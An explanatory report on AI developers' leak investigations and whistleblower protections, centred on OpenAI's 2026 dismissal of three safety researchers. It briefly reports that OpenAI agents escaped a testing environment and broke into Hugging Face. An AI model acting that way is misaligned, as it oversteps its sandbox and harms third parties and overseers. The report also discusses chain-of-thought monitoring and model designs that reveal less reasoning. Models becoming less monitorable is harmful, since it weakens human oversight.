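# How AI developers investigate leaks while protecting whistleblowers and employee trust

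## What AI developers keep secret and why insiders disclose it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold information that rivals and foreign governments want, and some of it also bears on whether their products are safe. When some of this information reaches an outsider, the company may investigate who passed it on and discipline or dismiss that person. The person is sometimes a thief or a spy, and sometimes an employee who thought the public, a government agency or an independent expert should know about a danger. The law may protect such an employee from punishment.

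Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of such models, defines frontier developers by how much computing power they use in training.

### What developers protect, and from whom

The most obvious secret is a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the file of weights and has suitable computers can run the model. Model designs (architectures) and training methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), groups them with related know-how as "algorithmic insights". Unlike weights, a stolen insight can't be run as a model, but it helps a recipient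 who already has chips, data and engineers to build better models with each new generation. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but designs and methods turn up in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways an adversary could obtain such insights. The experts judged the routes that rely on people and careless procedures highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. A company can lose a design without any file leaving the building, which leaves investigators little to trace except who talked to whom.

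Developers keep release plans confidential because a rival could use them to time its own launch. They also keep security weaknesses confidential because an intruder could exploit them, but employees may feel bound to report those weaknesses. For example, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV, in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, and the model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

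Developers try to guard their secrets against foreign states, competitors and departing staff. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* (2026), OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a friendly stranger with a child at a playground asks an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. Staff also move often between companies, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a lawsuit over confidential files against an engineer who left for OpenAI. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder concealed in a conference room.

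This secrecy fits poorly with the habits of many AI researchers, who come from universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely. NDTV reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness, partly to attract staff.

### Four kinds of insider event

Theft or spying is the clearest case. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, moved more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers out of its internal systems while secretly setting up businesses in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. McConnell (2026), in *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, points out that Ding used ordinary credentials and approved tools. The theft looked like ordinary work until someone asked where the files were going.

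People who leak to the press usually have a different aim, which is to make something public. In 2024, former OpenAI employees gave the news site Vox copies of the company's exit paperwork, and the resulting articles led OpenAI to change the paperwork.

Sharing with an outside evaluator is harder to classify. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are independent organisations that a developer lets examine its models or records. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. A person familiar with earlier dealings between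 evaluators and developers told Reuters that such terms are hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

Finally, an employee may report to a regulator or to the company's board. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the risk of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what information they were accused of leaking, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Neither that article nor the account of the memo links the memo to the dismissal. But a warning followed by a dismissal is a recurring sequence in this field, and it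 leaves outsiders unable to tell whether an employee was leaking information, warning of a danger or doing both.

A *leak* occurs when someone gives confidential company information to an outsider without the company's permission, whatever the motive. A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish. Whether a report is protected depends on its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. *Retaliation* is dismissal, demotion or other harm that an employer imposes because someone made a protected disclosure. A *covered employee* is a worker whom a given whistleblower law protects. SB 53 uses the term narrowly, so it excludes many people who work for a developer. A leak can also be a protected disclosure, because the law can protect a report that the company did not permit.

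*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose routine safety test reveals that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, and publicly misstates the test results. Suppose an employee has a ten-page memo about this, with nine pages on the test and one on the model's design, and consider four people who might receive it.

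- **An engineer at a rival company**, from whom the sender hopes to get a job. This is a leak and very probably theft of a trade secret. The nine pages about danger do not change that.
- **A reporter.** This is also a leak, though now the public may learn of the danger, and rivals may learn the design if the reporter prints it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Bullock and Arnold support, would not protect disclosures to the media.
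- **A researcher at an outside evaluator.** Here the answer depends on the evaluator's agreement with the company. Under terms like those between Anthropic and METR, the nine pages could be permitted sharing and the tenth a leak.
- **An official at a government agency.** The company gave no permission, so this too is a leak, and yet it is the version that whistleblower laws are most likely to protect. Had the employee gone to the company's own board, there would be no leak at all, since directors are not outsiders.

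An investigator who knows only that the memo leaked cannot tell which of these happened. Knowing the sender's motive may not be enough either, because an employee who sincerely wants to warn the public can still give a competitor the design.

### Contracts and the power to dismiss

In the United States most private employment is *at will*. Either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless the reason is one that the law forbids, such as race or retaliation. A company that suspects a leak therefore does not generally have to prove it before dismissing someone. If the employee sues for retaliation, the dispute is about the company's real reason. (Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, gives established staff more protection, and an employer there generally needs a fair reason.)

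Contracts further limit what employees may say. A *confidentiality agreement*, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids a person to reveal specified information. Employees commonly sign one when they join, and it usually still applies after they leave. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. Protecting trade secrets is an obvious reason for a confidentiality agreement but a weaker one for a non-disparagement agreement, since a former employee can call a company reckless without revealing how its models work. Courts may refuse to enforce either kind against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people silent even when the company would lose.

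### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The best-known dispute over such contracts arose in 2024 and concerned terms that OpenAI has since removed from its standard paperwork. Until that year, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement with both kinds of clause. Kelsey Piper of Vox, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, wrote that it barred them from criticising the company for life and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose their *vested equity*, the share of ownership they had already earned by working there. At start-ups, equity can be most of an employee's wealth, because people often accept lower salaries in exchange for it.

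Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away his freedom to criticise OpenAI later. He had worked there for two years on governance and safety, and he resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. In May he disclosed on the forum LessWrong that he had not signed and that the equity at stake came to about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. He was still not free to say everything, because the confidentiality agreement from his first day continued to apply.

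Vox published its first report on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that complicated his account. Harrison Dupré recounts in *Leaked OpenAI Documents Show Sam Altman Was Clearly Aware of Silencing Former Employees* that Altman's signature was on incorporation papers giving the company wide power to reclaim equity, and that OpenAI representatives had in some cases given departing staff seven days to decide. The documents don't establish whether Altman had read what he signed, but it is much clearer that the company used the threat of reclaiming equity.

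On 23 May OpenAI withdrew the terms. In a memo that CNBC reviewed, it told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

On 4 June thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Ramana Kumar. Their complaint was that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault, and that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many AI risks break no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

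1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of vested benefits to punish it;
2. a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
4. no retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

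The fourth principle is the most demanding because a company that follows it must tolerate some leaks. The signatories limited it by saying that employees should never release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. This leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee and employer in a dispute are unlikely to agree.

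OpenAI's spokesperson answered that rigorous debate was crucial and mentioned an anonymous hotline, open since April. In October 2024 the company published a Raising Concerns Policy, which prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies. It expanded the policy in January 2026. AIWI objects that the protections may be non-binding commitments and that the process is not clearly separate from executives and the legal department. Anthropic began removing similar non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. By January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had given Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0.

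In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which includes whistleblower provisions. Federal bills were still pending in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to pass and improve them. AI developers still generally use confidentiality agreements, and most leak investigations now focus on whether someone broke those agreements or the company's rules for handling information.

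### The stages of an investigation

An investigation begins with a *report or suspicion*, when an employee raises a concern or a secret appears in a news story. This is often also the point of *notice*, when a person or company learns, or should know, that an investigation or lawsuit is under way or likely. The next step is *tracing*, in which investigators work out who had the information and who was in touch with the recipient.

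In the *search*, investigators examine phones, laptops and accounts. Careful investigators work on a *forensic image*, an exact copy of a device's storage. They compute the image's *hash value*, a short code that changes if the data change, and keep a *chain of custody*, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. They may also find that an app such as Signal was set to use *disappearing messages*, which are deleted automatically after a chosen time.

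*Preservation* means keeping records that might matter later, usually through a *litigation hold*, an instruction to stop deleting them. Although it is fourth in this list, it should start at notice, before tracing or searching can disturb the records.

The last step is the *decision* to clear, discipline or dismiss the employee. An employee may argue that the stated reason is a *pretext* that hides the real one. If the decision makes colleagues too afraid of the consequences to raise legitimate concerns, it has had a *chilling effect*. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, the company stressed its need for trust, while the researchers stressed their former colleagues' fear of speaking, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

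| Stage | The company's interest | The employee's interest | The public's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report or suspicion | Learning early of a loss or a danger | Raising a concern without becoming a suspect | Warnings that reach someone able to act |
| Tracing | Finding the source before more gets out | Not falling under suspicion merely for knowing an outsider | Stopping theft without exposing people who went to the authorities |
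| Search | Seeing the files and messages that could settle the matter | Keeping private life and talks with a lawyer out of view | Evidence that a court can rely on |
| Preservation | Keeping proof, and avoiding blame for destroying it | Keeping proof of past warnings and of innocence | Survival of records about a danger |
| Decision | Enforcing its rules on sensitive information | A stated reason and a chance to answer it | Punishment for spies that does not silence other staff |

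## The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak about the design of one of its models. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they leaked nothing, and that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. The two sides agree on much of the sequence of events but disagree about how to interpret it. OpenAI has not published the findings that might settle the dispute.

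### What the researchers were working on

In late 2024 OpenAI introduced models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Staff can read this text, the *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that such checks work. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to keep models monitorable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. According to the article, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs in summer 2026 that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Such a design could be both a valuable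 trade secret and a safety problem.

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included about two dozen staff, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt. If all of that is right, sharing it was not a leak, although permission to discuss a proposal does not necessarily include permission to share the text. OpenAI has not said publicly what it authorised.

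Korbak had a separate reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, and METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the agents' logs. The team worked from OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the team, says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

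People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR's evaluators should be able to see. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep its intellectual property out of their view, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Korbak's job was to talk to the evaluators, and he was on record as wanting to tell them more. People reviewing the case could see that as principle or as a motive for leaking.

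Wang's work was further from the leaked subject. She co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. Because so many of her colleagues signed, Wang's support for pacing can't by itself explain why OpenAI dismissed her.

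### From a news story to three dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X. He also said he worried that it might start a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

The three researchers were publicly outspoken that month. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators more access to the company.

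Within weeks of The Information's story, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating the leak. Its global security investigations team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, "among others", so it questioned more people than OpenAI later dismissed. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. No published account describes what would have happened if they had refused, and the law limits what an employer may demand to see on a private device. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him.

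OpenAI suspected the researchers of telling Greenblatt about its model designs. If investigators also thought that Greenblatt was the source for The Information, they believed that an employee had told Greenblatt and that he had told a reporter. Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information and never shares such information with reporters. The three researchers say they have never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

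When security officers examined the phones, they saw that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt. The Journal wrote only "some", though later headlines tended to attribute this to all three. Only Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI raised it as a reason for dismissal. The setting does not show what the messages said. The published accounts also leave out when anyone turned it on, which matters a good deal legally. They report that the owners unlocked the phones and officers examined them. They do not report that OpenAI took the phones away, or that anyone deleted messages after learning of the inquiry.

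About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak recalled the head of safety telling him that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He learned only afterwards that Balesni and Wang had lost their jobs too.

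Sources differ on the day of the dismissals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives Thursday 1 October. The Journal certainly broke the news that day, and OpenAI confirmed it, but the Journal's sources said OpenAI had "recently" told staff about the dismissals. The researchers, writing on 8 October, and OpenAI, writing on 9 October, both said only "last week". The dismissals therefore happened between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, and 1 October may be only the date of the news. Counting back a week puts the phone examinations at about 21 to 24 September.

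In its first public statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that their work required. The company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* pointed out that OpenAI did not specify what information was involved or how it was mishandled. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation.

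### The open letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The researchers answered with a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They published it on X on Thursday 8 October. OpenAI must have had it earlier, because a research leader had responded to it in a memo to staff the day before.

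Korbak and colleagues denied being The Information's source and said they did not know who was. They added that they had no reason to leak the story, since it undermined their own effort to get several companies to agree on limits. This is plausible and fits Pachocki's worry that the report would encourage a race, but it isn't strong evidence that they were not the source. People who leak to the press often misjudge the effect, and an investigator would not rule out suspects just because they had little reason to leak.

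The researchers objected to the rules as much as to the accusation. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies for it as the work went on, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal one month was a ground for dismissal the next, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

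OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They stood by the dismissals and said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also endorsed outside assessment and an industry-wide commitment to monitorability. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and a public exchange was unlikely to resolve anything.

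The phrase about a breach beyond the letter is the most important in the reply and the hardest to interpret. The researchers may have known of a more serious allegation and left it out, or OpenAI may never have put the allegation to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that the company did not claim to have told them what the further breach was.

### Where the accounts conflict

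| Researcher | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels"; disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job; he tried to follow rules that were still being written; disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not an approved app, but its use was not the sole reason | KJZZ; Hindustan Times; Korbak and colleagues |
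| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property; disappearing messages | He never shared intellectual property; he had authorisation, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The same about Signal | KJZZ; Hindustan Times; Korbak and colleagues |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access with permission, for recruiting; she had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem | Hindustan Times; Korbak and colleagues |

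The researchers deny sharing confidential information more firmly than they deny breaking company rules. They say they never shared any confidential information with an outsider, but they write only that they do not *believe* they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to act within policy. Balesni's authorisation is compatible with OpenAI's objection to Signal, because a person can have permission to discuss a subject with someone and still break a rule by discussing it on the wrong app. The authorisation would therefore be a much better defence against a charge of leaking than against a charge of using an unapproved channel.

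Korbak's description also became more specific. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and had given no details or other reasons. Later that month he told the Journal about unsanctioned channels, and both he and Balesni said that OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages. The two accounts are consistent if "how he communicated" meant Signal, but the later one includes a detail that, going by the earlier one, OpenAI never gave him. All three say they never got a written explanation, so there may be no agreed record of what OpenAI told them in those meetings.

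OpenAI says that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was probably one of the reasons. The company has not said whether other staff used Signal for work without losing their jobs. Korbak says that disappearing messages are ordinary practice across Silicon Valley. If colleagues at OpenAI used them too, the company would need to explain why it acted only against the people it dismissed.

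Wang's case is the least explained. She says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, with nothing to show which were which, and that she could not remove the access herself. She had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. Ordinary reading of such an inbox could look like repeated intrusion in an access log, though only OpenAI has the log. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If so, the reason Wang says she was given at her dismissal was not the real complaint, or was only part of it. The complaint might have been about what she did with something she read, but OpenAI has not said that, and she denies sharing the email's contents with anyone.

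The dismissals may be connected with a rumour inside the company. The researchers wrote that they had heard of allegations about a shared "board-level memo". They said that nobody at OpenAI had raised the allegations with them and that they thought the allegations rested on a mistaken assumption. They did not describe the memo or say which of them it concerned. OpenAI has not confirmed that the memo played any part in its decision.

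OpenAI did add one claim in a statement to NPR: each of the three had violated policy more than once, and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This is the company's clearest answer to the suggestion that it punished people for talking to METR. It has not given an example. It has also left undisclosed:

- what the sensitive information was, and whether it had anything to do with Astra's design;
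- who received it, and by what route;
- which written policies each researcher broke, and when those policies came into force;
- whether investigators ever identified The Information's source;
- whether any of the other people they questioned faced discipline.

OpenAI did not name any of the three, in either of its statements, as the source of the story that began the inquiry. An investigation into one suspicion can properly lead to a dismissal for something else it uncovers. But the public heard about the leak and the three dismissals together, and many people will have assumed the company had caught its leakers.

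The public record firmly establishes only that Korbak used an unapproved app for some of his conversations with an outsider he was supposed to be talking to. Everything more serious rests on OpenAI's word. The company may have good evidence despite its silence, and Mowshowitz accepts that an employer can have legal, ethical and practical reasons to keep quiet about former staff. OpenAI's agreement with the researchers' recommendations is little evidence that it means to follow them, because, as Mowshowitz observes, it would have endorsed them either way.

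The researchers' belief that OpenAI wanted to silence them is also an inference, based mainly on the timing and the weakness of the reasons they say they were given. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, two had helped to investigate the company's most embarrassing incident, and Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni himself has allowed for another explanation. After the Journal published the details about Signal, he wrote that part of him wished the cause was only a "badly executed investigation" by paranoid and tired people after a turbulent summer, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If that was the cause, the dismissals would be unjust but not retaliatory. No court has yet applied the legal tests for retaliation to this case.

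### Reactions in Congress and elsewhere

Politicians reacted before the researchers had spoken. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, on the day the news broke. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported his remark and his promise to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. The month before, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill to pause the development of advanced AI. Shaunna Thomas, who runs a political action committee called Guardrails Alliance, accused OpenAI of punishing insiders for their warnings. OpenAI had not yet named the researchers, so neither Casar nor Thomas could have known what they had done.

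Former OpenAI employees were also critical. Pamela Mishkin argued that embedded evaluators can work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and the evaluators, and that the dismissals undermined this trust. Girish Sastry wrote that the company had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Mowshowitz, who collected these comments, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while current staff said nothing. He attributed this largely to OpenAI's record, so the reaction is better evidence of the company's reputation than of what happened in this case.

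On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent Altman a letter making the demand Casar had promised. They asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

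The lawmakers connected the dismissals with an older complaint. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention those warnings. This helps explain why members of Congress were unwilling to accept a general assurance, though it has no direct bearing on whether Balesni, Korbak or Wang broke a rule.

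The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", and the word "apparent" is needed because their legal status is uncertain. The public accounts say the three raised concerns with colleagues, executives and a board member, but mention no report to a government agency.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published a reply to the lawmakers, and news outlets had reported no lawsuit or agency complaint from the researchers, though there could be a private reply or an unreported filing. The note of 9 October came from OpenAI's research leaders, not from the committee the researchers had written to, and it did not mention any review by the board. The twenty Democrats could not compel an answer in October because their party was in the minority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain the power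 to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had been through a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking. He belonged to its superalignment team, which worked on preventing a future superintelligent system from going rogue. Silicon reported at the time that the dismissal followed an internal investigation. The public learned what Aschenbrenner was supposed to have leaked only when he described it himself. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

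Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. The document was about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work), and he wanted comments on it. He said that he had checked it for sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him rather than warning him because he had sent board members his memo about the risk of foreign espionage.

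OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* presented the details as true "at least according to Leopold", and they still rest on his account.

Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Each man says he removed sensitive details from a document about safety and shared it with outside researchers whose opinion he valued, and that this was normal practice among his colleagues. Each had also raised a safety or security matter with a board member. OpenAI said it had punished both men for how they handled information, not for raising concerns.

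Aschenbrenner says he learned which document and which line led to his dismissal. That let him dispute the charge in public and let outsiders judge whether a planning date was really a secret. Balesni, Korbak and Wang have no specific line to dispute. Mowshowitz suspects that the earlier case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later dismissals, because giving an explicit reason had made the company look worse. This is a guess about motives, and OpenAI could also have stayed silent out of caution about private employment matters.

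By autumn 2026, OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy had been public for two years, so employees who believed the company had punished them for speaking up could point to a written promise that Aschenbrenner never had.

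## How a concern is received, investigated and recorded

An employee who raises a concern inside the company has leaked nothing, and most people who report wrongdoing start there. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the insider had first reported internally in 75% of successful whistleblower cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The second figure is high partly because an employer can punish only a reporter it knows about, and someone who reports internally is easier to identify than someone who goes straight to a regulator. An internal channel therefore has to protect the identity of the person who raised the concern while getting it to someone who can act on it.

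Two laws set minimum terms for reporting channels. California's SB 53 requires one from every *large frontier developer*, meaning a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states carry out through their own laws, requires one from private employers with at least 50 workers. The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Google DeepMind's London staff fall outside the Directive because Britain left the EU before member states had to apply it.

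### From report to closure

In this version of the example, the employee gives the company the ten-page memo about the cyberattack test, the weak safeguards and the misleading public statement.

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the company to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a breach of SB 53's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a *catastrophic risk*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,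 in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The memo may not fit this definition. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that an attack directed by a human falls outside the definition, no matter how much damage it causes. The misleading statement is a safer basis for the report, because SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

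The Directive gives the employer seven days to acknowledge a report. SB 53 has no such deadline, though its monthly updates mean the reporter should hear something within about a month. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets a target of two business days for acknowledging reports of misconduct.

OpenAI then handles the report differently depending on whether it treats it as *misconduct* or as an *AI safety concern*. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work, and a credible allegation leads to an investigation. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which works with subject experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The split makes sense because researchers often disagree in good faith about how dangerous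 a model is, and an investigator trained to look for fraud can't settle that disagreement.

But the split could determine what happens to the memo. If its author objects that the safeguards are weak, and the executives who approved them had read the test results, Compliance could close the case without deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. If the author alleges that the company misstated its compliance in breach of SB 53, the same ten-page memo should lead to a misconduct investigation. An employee who doesn't know this may well describe the problem in terms that get the weaker review.

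Whoever investigates a report should have no stake in the outcome. The Directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, which typically goes to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, creates a conflict of interest that the company has partly addressed. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop and release models, and also receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Under the July 2026 version, staff can instead report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be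 a board member. In December 2025, according to AIWI, reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president. The new rule is stronger on paper, although a board member can also be an executive.

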